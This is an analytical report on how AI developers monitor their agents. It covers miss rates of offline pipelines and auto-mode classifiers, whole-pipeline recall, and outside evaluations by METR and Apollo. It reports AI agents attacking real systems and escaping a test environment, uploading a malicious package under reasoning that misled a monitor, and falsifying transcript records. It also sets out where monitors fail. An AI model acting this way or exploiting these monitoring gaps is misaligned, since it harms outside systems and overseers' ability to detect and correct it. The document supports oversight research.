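In its chain of thought, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated, although most of the evidence suggested they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the session on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning only three times. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying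 on. The company found no attempt to conceal anything.

### The same record with and without the reasoning

Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the four incidents. One of the monitors was its offline pipeline, in which a language model reviews transcripts after the fact and a second stage filters its flags. The pipeline flagged about 1% of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was not. Anthropic concluded that the pipeline would probably have missed the incident with the reasoning included. The monitor had classified the activity as allowed because of the claim that everything was simulated.

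| Model | What happened | Offline pipeline | Actions auto mode would deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package | Flags about 1% of actions with reasoning, 50% without | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped on realising it was real | Catches the incident, but probably only because of the reasoning | 7% |

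Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The internal research model eventually wrote about the harm it was causing, and without those remarks the pipeline would probably have missed the incident. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and accept a flag from either version, which would have caught all three incidents. However, the false alarm rate could then be as high as the sum of the two versions' rates.

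Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for either version. The version without reasoning may be better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones, or it may flag more of everything. Running both versions on well-behaved attempts at the same cybersecurity tests would show which.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests in its released models, show even more clearly why harmless comparisons are needed. They would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved model just as quickly, so these three catches are little evidence of how well they recognise misconduct. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

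### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the incidents the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the run. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It asks outside testers to check that their environments are isolated, state what is in scope, and monitor runs in real time.

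Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning can sway a monitor and that developers should test for this specifically. It is running an extra offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these while it works to make the main pipeline more robust. It reports that the new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no rates. Because the company built these monitors in response to the incidents, catching the same incidents is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be.

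### Actions, transcripts and incidents

A monitor that flags only 1% of harmful actions may still catch every transcript that contains them. If an agent takes 200 harmful actions in one transcript, the monitor flags two, and either flag could lead a reviewer to open the transcript and discover the whole incident.

One incident can also span several transcripts. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company. Suppose that each run had contained 200 harmful actions and a monitor had flagged two actions in one run and none in the others:

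| Unit | Flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 2 of 800 | 99.75% |
| Transcript | 1 of 4 | 75% |
| Incident | 1 of 1 | 0% |

Whether to measure misses per incident or per action depends on what a flag is for. A reviewing monitor has to bring an incident to someone's attention, so the miss rate per incident matters most, provided that someone acts on the flag. A blocking monitor has to stop particular actions. If auto mode denies 7% of an agent's actions, or about one in 14, that would be enough to alert a reviewer. But if a single command does all the damage, and auto mode is no more likely to deny it than any other action, the command will get through 93% of the time.

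Rerunning a blocking monitor on an old transcript also can't show what would have happened after the first block, because in live use the agent would learn of the denial and might change course. Anthropic explored this by letting the models continue from points where auto mode would have blocked them. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and ran into further blocks, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked it so seldom that it might have done harm before being blocked.

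Counting incidents also makes the sample very small, however many actions the transcripts contain. With the reasoning included, the offline pipeline would have missed one of three incidents, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

### Why per-action rates don't multiply

It is tempting to calculate the miss rate per transcript from the rate per action. If a monitor flags each harmful action with probability p, and its decisions are independent, then over n actions

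chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% flag rate and 200 actions, the formula gives an 87% chance of flagging at least one action. The Mythos 5 session had about 1,880 actions, for which the formula puts the chance of flagging none below one in 100 million. Anthropic nevertheless thinks its pipeline would probably have missed the incident.

The formula fails because the actions in a transcript share the same task, the same history and often the same explanation from the agent. A monitor that accepts the explanation at action 100 will probably still accept it at action 101. In an extreme case, a monitor might flag every action in one transcript out of 100 and none in the other 99. It would still flag 1% of actions overall, but it would catch only 1% of the transcripts.

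The same problem arises in a milder case. Suppose the agent's explanation completely misleads the monitor in half of all transcripts, and the monitor flags 50% of actions in the other half. Its average flag rate is 25%, so the formula predicts that it will catch practically every transcript with 200 harmful actions, but it will catch only half of them.

More generally, if p is the average flag rate in transcripts with n harmful actions each, the share of transcripts with at least one flag can be anywhere from p to n × p, capped at 100%. For 200 actions and a 1% flag rate, the range is 1% to 100%. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting flagged transcripts directly.

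Shared context doesn't fully explain Anthropic's conclusion, because 1% of 1,880 actions would still be about 19 flags. The company may have calculated the percentage from fewer actions. In a separate analysis of the session, Anthropic describes three cases as about 1% of all actions, which implies a total of about 270. If the monitoring percentage is also based on that total, it represents about three flags, which the pipeline's second stage could have removed.

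Sampling could also have contributed. The pipeline reads as little as 0.2% of some internal tool-use traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' summary of the company's document. If it had picked individual actions at random at that rate, it would have read about four of the 1,880. Assuming independence, the chance of at least one flag would have been about 4% with the reasoning and 85% without it. That fits Anthropic's conclusion, but the company doesn't offer sampling as an explanation.

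### Auto mode's published error rates

Auto mode checks an agent's actions so that users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of approval requests. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file, and a classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons about any action the first one flagged and can let it through.

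Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's text so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into allowing an action. The offline pipeline read Mythos 5's reasoning, so it lacked this protection.

The intervals in this table are for both stages together and use the published rates, which are rounded.

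| Measure | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Misses on real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Misses on synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses on real cases. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would mean a 55% chance of at least one wrongful denial in a session with 200 harmless actions to check. The chance is probably lower because the actions share context. A denial therefore doesn't end the session, and the agent can look for a safer approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the system turns to the user.

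The 17% miss rate may be too low, although Anthropic calls it "the honest number". The 52 cases are actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so they exclude failures nobody noticed. The team also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should see, which tends to lower the measured miss rate. The first-stage rate of 6.6% can't be a simple count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case the intervals are only approximate.

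The classifier missed real overreaching actions about three times as often as synthetic data theft, and the intervals don't overlap. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so this doesn't prove that real cases are always harder. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Permission is probably less often in doubt when an action tries to send sensitive data to an outside destination.

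### Longer sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best published evidence on auto mode, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A long transcript gives a monitor more to read, including more of the agent's own account of what it is doing, but auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length.

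This is encouraging, but it may not apply to monitors that read the full transcript. Auto mode's classifier reads a much shortened one. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on the company's set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text makes the transcript harder to follow and lets the agent's view of its own actions sway the classifier. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous in themselves, so the classifier didn't need a long history to interpret them.

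The Mythos 5 session shows how strongly an accumulated history can affect a language model's judgement. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it uploaded the package, more than 1,000 actions later, the share was close to zero. These answers came from the agent itself, but a monitor built on a similar model could make the same mistake if it read the same history.

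The model had also taken more and more actions that it might try to justify, so length isn't the only possible cause. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could place the same harmful action after histories of different lengths and compare recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Tests that leave out long transcripts can't detect the problem, and the pilot with Kimi K2.6 left out 45% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts because of their length.

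### What constructed cases can show

Auto mode's miss rate varies enormously from test to test. On the commands planted in the human study, it was 11%. Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, found a rate of 12%, and this fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. An outside stress test that deliberately made it unclear what the agent was allowed to do found a rate of 81%, or 115 of 142 harmful actions, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

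In the stress test, auto mode also blocked 20% of the harmless actions, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of ordinary use. So the 81% miss rate can't be explained simply by the classifier blocking less readily. When the researchers counted only the kinds of action that go to the classifier, the miss rate was 70%. Some of the misses behind the 81% were therefore actions that auto mode's fixed rules had allowed without a check.

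These results can all be correct, because the miss rate in real use depends on which failures occur:

overall miss rate = the sum over kinds of failure of (share of real failures of that kind × miss rate on that kind)

Constructed cases can help estimate a monitor's miss rate on each kind of failure, but not how common each kind is. They also leave out any kind that nobody thought to construct. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the failures its developers tested, but 10% of real failures are of an untested kind, of which it misses 99%. Its true miss rate is 14.4%, almost three times the measured 5%. Adding more cases of the familiar kinds would narrow the confidence interval around 5% without moving it closer to 14.4%.

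Constructed cases are much better for comparing two versions of a monitor. Apollo kept some attacks hidden from Anthropic and used them to test the strengthened classifier. The new version caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the change helped with new attacks from the same source. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate as the rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

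Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is uncertain because a language model did the grading and users may have chosen manual approval for different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are neither miss rates nor rates of harm across all sessions.

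### When a measured miss rate applies to real use

In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (AISI, November 2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23% for one monitor, depending on how they made the test cases. They argue that a developer who wants to apply such a miss rate to real use needs a "legitimacy argument", a stated reason to think that results on the test cases are informative about real failures.

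The test cases differ from real failures in three ways. The agent doesn't behave as it would under its normal instructions. The test environment may not resemble the places where people will use the agent. Testers choose the harmful goal in advance, while a real failure may not match any goal they thought of. The tests still have value, but a miss rate of 0.2% on test cases may not be the same in use. A developer who believes the true rate is closer to 0.2% than to 23% has to explain why the cases with the low rate are more realistic.

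Developers often argue that their tests are deliberately harder than real use, so a monitor that passes them should also cope with real failures. Griffin and colleagues see two problems with this argument. If the tests are extremely hard and the monitor does badly, people can easily dismiss the result as unrealistic. If the tests are less extreme, it is hard to show that they are harder than real failures. Artificial features of a test case can also raise or lower the miss rate. For example, an agent may repeat phrases from its test instructions that make its purpose obvious to the monitor.

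The Mythos 5 incident illustrates why difficulty can't be treated as a single scale. Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding anything, yet its reasoning misled the monitor. A test in which agents tried hard to conceal their actions might have been harder than the incident in that respect and still not have included this kind of reasoning. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test that produced it. Passing a hard test shows that a monitor can handle the difficulties in that test, but the developer still has to argue that real failures won't involve different ones.

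Real incidents avoid this objection because they are the failures that monitors are supposed to catch, but a developer has to find them first. Anthropic's initial search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic, this search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. It's reassuring that Claude recognised the Mythos 5 incident, since the offline pipeline would probably have missed it. But the review could have missed other incidents in which the agent's reasoning was equally persuasive.

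Past incidents may also become less relevant as models change. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A monitor that catches every known incident has been tested on earlier models' mistakes, and the next model may make different ones.

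## Company monitoring pipelines: from an AI's action to a human decision

A monitor's flag is useful only if someone reads it and decides what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors over the AI agents they use internally. Several steps separate a flag from a decision, and a real failure can be missed at any of them. Whole-pipeline recall is the share of harmful outputs that lead to a human decision. It can't exceed the first monitor's recall, and it may be much lower.

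### From a transcript to a decision

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual process. A monitor flags a transcript, and later filters may discard the flag. People then read the remaining flagged transcripts, judge whether they are worrying and choose a response.

The company must first decide which monitor reads what. The best monitors are too expensive to run on everything, so developers often run cheap ones broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier work, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers. This sorting affects overall recall. For example, if a strong monitor catches 95% of the failures it reads, a weak one catches 60%, and the sorting rules send 70% of failures to the strong one, together they catch about 85%.

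Anthropic's pipeline summarises transcripts and includes human review. OpenAI's system grades its alerts by severity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from the system's first five months went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read properly.

The count doesn't show how well the system works, though. The alerts from staff's deliberate tests could be used to calculate recall on those tests if OpenAI also gave the number of tests. For example, if 400 of 500 tests had raised alerts, recall would be 80%.

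### Multiplying the stages

For a harmful transcript,

whole-pipeline recall = P(monitored) × P(flagged | monitored) × P(kept by filters | flagged) × P(escalated | kept)

where "escalated" means that a reviewer recognises the problem and passes it on for a decision. The table follows 1,000 harmful transcripts through a hypothetical pipeline.

| Stage | Rate | Harmful transcripts left | Lost at this stage |
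|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| The filters keep it | 80% | 684 | 171 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 616 | 68 |

About 62% of the failures reach a human decision, even though every stage passes on at least 80% of the failures it receives. A company that published only the first monitor's 95% would be reporting on the stage that loses the fewest failures. Making that monitor perfect would raise whole-pipeline recall to 65%, while making the filters perfect would raise it to 77%.

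The filters are still worth having. If reviewers can read only 200 of 1,000 flags and choose them at random, they will see about 20% of the real failures. Filters that cut the queue to 200 and keep 80% of the real failures let them see four times as many.

But a filter can get worse without anyone noticing. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates its filters without evaluating the effect on recall. If an update to the hypothetical filters cut the share of real failures they keep from 80% to 60%, whole-pipeline recall would fall from 62% to 46%. Reviewers could mistake the change for an improvement because their queue would get shorter.

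A gain at one stage raises the final figure in proportion. METR found that monitors with access to agents' reasoning caught 80% of failures on average, compared with 52% without it. Put into the table in place of the 95%, those two rates give whole-pipeline recall of 52% and 34%. (The Mythos 5 incident shows that reasoning can also mislead a monitor, so the gain isn't guaranteed.)

### Measuring each stage on the right cases

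The multiplication works only if the company measures each rate on the failures that passed the previous stage. Testing each component separately on the same set of harmful transcripts is easier, but the company can't simply multiply the rates from those tests.

If a monitor flags 60% of a test set of failures and a filter keeps 60% of the same set, multiplying the two rates suggests that 36% will pass both. The true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if the two overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if they recognise exactly the same transcripts. A monitor and a filter built from similar language models probably recognise many of the same failures, which would put the figure above 36%. However, a filter designed to remove borderline flags would discard many of the failures that only a very sensitive monitor had caught.

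For any number of stages, whole-pipeline recall is at least 100% minus the sum of the stages' separate miss rates, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the lowest recall of any single stage. If the four recall rates in the table came from separate tests on all failures, whole-pipeline recall could be anywhere from 55% to 80%.

A company can avoid the problem by testing the whole pipeline at once. It runs agents that act out harmful behaviour in its ordinary systems and counts how many runs end in a human decision. If 62 out of 100 do, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 71%. The test has to begin with an agent at work, because handing a transcript directly to the monitor doesn't test whether the monitor would have received it. The reviewers also shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may read those more carefully than usual.

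### What counts as monitored

OpenAI reported that monitoring covered more than 99.9% of traffic. Charnock and colleagues use this figure to show how high coverage in one category can leave gaps in another. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors missed the incident because the ones that read chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training runs and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

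Outside researchers later estimated much lower coverage. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe how an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system. One of their main aims was to estimate the fraction of agent activity that OpenAI monitored. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. In the table above, a monitored share of 75% would give a whole-pipeline recall of 51%, and 94% would give 64%.

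The two coverage figures may not conflict. SecurityBrief New Zealand described OpenAI's system as monitoring coding agents, while METR's estimate concerns agents more generally. The estimate also describes the system on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Anyone reporting the share of traffic monitored therefore needs to give a date and define precisely which traffic the figure covers.

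The formula requires the share of failures that monitors read. Even a precise figure for the share of traffic they read is a valid substitute only if failures are as common in monitored traffic as elsewhere. If monitors cover 90% of traffic but failures are three times as common in the rest, monitors read only 75% of the failures, and whole-pipeline recall falls from 62% to 51%. Experimental work and new kinds of evaluation could plausibly be both riskier and less well covered, which is a good reason to report coverage separately for each kind of deployment.

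The transcript a monitor reads can also be incomplete. In their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because of container resets and runs that ended early. They also found that agents had falsified records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A company that measures monitoring by counting transcripts would count all of these as monitored. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

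### What the published rates leave out

GovAI's main criticism is that outsiders can't tell how effective either company's pipeline is. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are constructed test cases, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person.

Charnock and colleagues put Anthropic's reported catch rates above 80%. At a catch rate of 80%, with filters and reviewers as good as those in the table, 58% of failures in monitored traffic would reach a human decision. If the filters kept only 40% of the caught failures, 29% of all failures in that traffic would. Anthropic may not know which figure is closer to the truth, since it says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages.

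GovAI also objects that outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's perfect record on failures reported by employees if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 200 real failures, and employees report only the 20 obvious ones. If the monitor flags those 20 and 40% of the other 180, it catches 92 of the 200, or 46%, but its record on failures reported by employees is still perfect.

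A standard method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates a total from two overlapping searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 92 × 20 / 20 = 92 failures, which would mean that the monitor had missed nothing. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that whether an employee reports a failure is unrelated to whether the monitor flags it, but obvious failures are more likely to be both reported and flagged.

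To close these gaps, GovAI recommends five disclosures. The middle column gives the values for the hypothetical pipeline, where they can be calculated.

| What companies should do | Example | Relevant evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, by type of deployment | 90% | OpenAI's figure of under 0.1% unmonitored, and METR's estimate of 75% to 94% |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 76% | Anthropic's catch rate, which is for the first stage only |
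| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | 90% | Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated human review |
| Report the time from an attack to its detection | – | The timing of individual cases at OpenAI |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble possible real ones | – | Miss rates that vary widely with the design of the attacks |

The second disclosure combines the monitor and the filters in one number (95% × 80% = 76%). This is sensible because outsiders don't need to know which component lost a case, and the company doesn't have to describe its filters. Multiplying the first three disclosures gives the whole pipeline's recall, 62%, if failures are as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic.

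When GovAI wrote, it knew of no companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about offline monitoring. Published monitor tests have since become more common. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) says that developers report results on synthetic attacks, and cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the safety reports for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Such results meet GovAI's second request only if they count the attacks that reach a person, rather than those a monitor flags.

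### Detection delay

Recall is the same whether a failure is caught after a minute or after a month. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. Nearly 90% of the delay therefore came after the review began, and a faster monitor could have saved 15 minutes at most.

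GovAI's fourth disclosure, the time from an attack to its detection, would be 15 minutes in this case, but the agent could act for almost three hours. Companies would give a better idea of the possible damage by also reporting the time until someone stopped the agent or decided to let it continue.

How much the delay matters depends on the harm. In the Mythos 5 incident, outside systems installed the malicious package in the hour before PyPI removed it, so a three-hour response would have been too late. Delay also matters in training, where behaviour that nobody reviews in time can be trained into the model. Charnock and colleagues note that, at Anthropic, people review only some of what the training-time monitors flag.

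An average delay can be misleading because it leaves out missed failures. One pipeline might catch 60 of 100 failures, each after an hour. Another might catch the same 60 after an hour and 20 more after ten hours. The second is better, but its average delay is 3.25 hours, compared with one hour for the first.

A more useful measure is recall within a time limit, the share of all failures on which someone reaches a decision within a given time. Both pipelines score 60% at one hour, and the second scores 80% at ten hours. Reporting recall at two or three time limits would show outsiders how much a pipeline catches and how quickly.

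OpenAI mostly monitors its coding agents' actions after they happen. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, shorter delays could eventually allow the company to turn this monitoring into a blocking monitor.

### METR's tests and Apollo's claims

METR and Apollo Research have both worked out ways for outsiders to check a monitoring system. METR's two-person team at OpenAI focused on what fraction of agent activity the company monitors and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The researchers could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

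METR found new vulnerabilities and described its results in a 61-page report for OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. In March 2026, METR had carried out a similar three-week exercise on a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and had also found several new vulnerabilities.

Apollo begins with what the developer says. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn set out six claims, which begin with coverage, capability and trust:

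- Monitors run in every setting where the company uses agents internally.
- Monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI operates inside the company without permission.
- The monitors, which are often the developer's own models, can themselves be trusted.

The framework is also concerned with whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately, which no recall figure covers.

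METR's exercise put the burden of proof on the outsiders, who had to find the weaknesses. If they had found none, readers would have had to ask how hard they had looked. Apollo's approach puts the burden on the developer, which has to commit to a claim that evidence could contradict. METR's estimate of 75% to 94% would have falsified the coverage claim for OpenAI in July, because the claim allows no exceptions.

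The capability claim is harder to test as worded, because "would detect it" sets neither a minimum recall nor a time limit, and evaluators can't show that a monitor will never miss anything. A testable version might say that at least 90% of staged rogue deployments lead to a human decision within an hour. METR's questions have a similar gap, since a company could monitor all its agents' activity and prevent any tampering while its filters still discard most of the real failures.

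Outside evaluators have so far paid least attention to the later stages, escalation and review. Charnock and colleagues found no mention of an assessment of these stages in METR's account of its work at Anthropic, and the later exercise at OpenAI also focused on other questions. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated these stages itself.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether reasoning relevant to it would be detectable. These questions correspond to four claims in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Only the last two questions bear directly on monitoring, so the pilot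 may reveal little about what happens after a monitor raises a flag.

### Why companies hold back, and the case for inside access

Charnock and colleagues describe three concerns that developers may have about letting evaluators in, two of which are also reasons to be careful about publishing details. Information about internal systems could help competitors or people who want to misuse the models, and the findings could damage a company's reputation or end up in court. They cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to take part.

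The third concern is the time and money that assessments take. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six, and the AI analysis cost roughly $400,000.

These concerns apply much more to a monitor's instructions than to its error rates. A company can say that 76% of its synthetic attacks reached human review without revealing what the attacks were or how the filters work. A low figure would be embarrassing, but Charnock and colleagues argue that developers largely have to accept that risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. Even with published rates, outsiders would still rely on the company to choose the test cases and the denominators.

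Reviewers who rely only on a company's own documents can notice a weak argument or a missing rate, but they can't measure the rate themselves. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

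Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Outside testers can't learn about either from the finished model's answers. METR said that one of the flaws it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

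Evaluators who work inside a company must be independent of it for their findings to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make their payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly meets the letter's demand for transparency because it allows Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

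Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have the same access as employees who do similar work. They prefer continuous assessment to occasional visits because companies keep changing their monitoring. When METR published its estimate of OpenAI's coverage, the estimate was three months old and no longer described the system in use.
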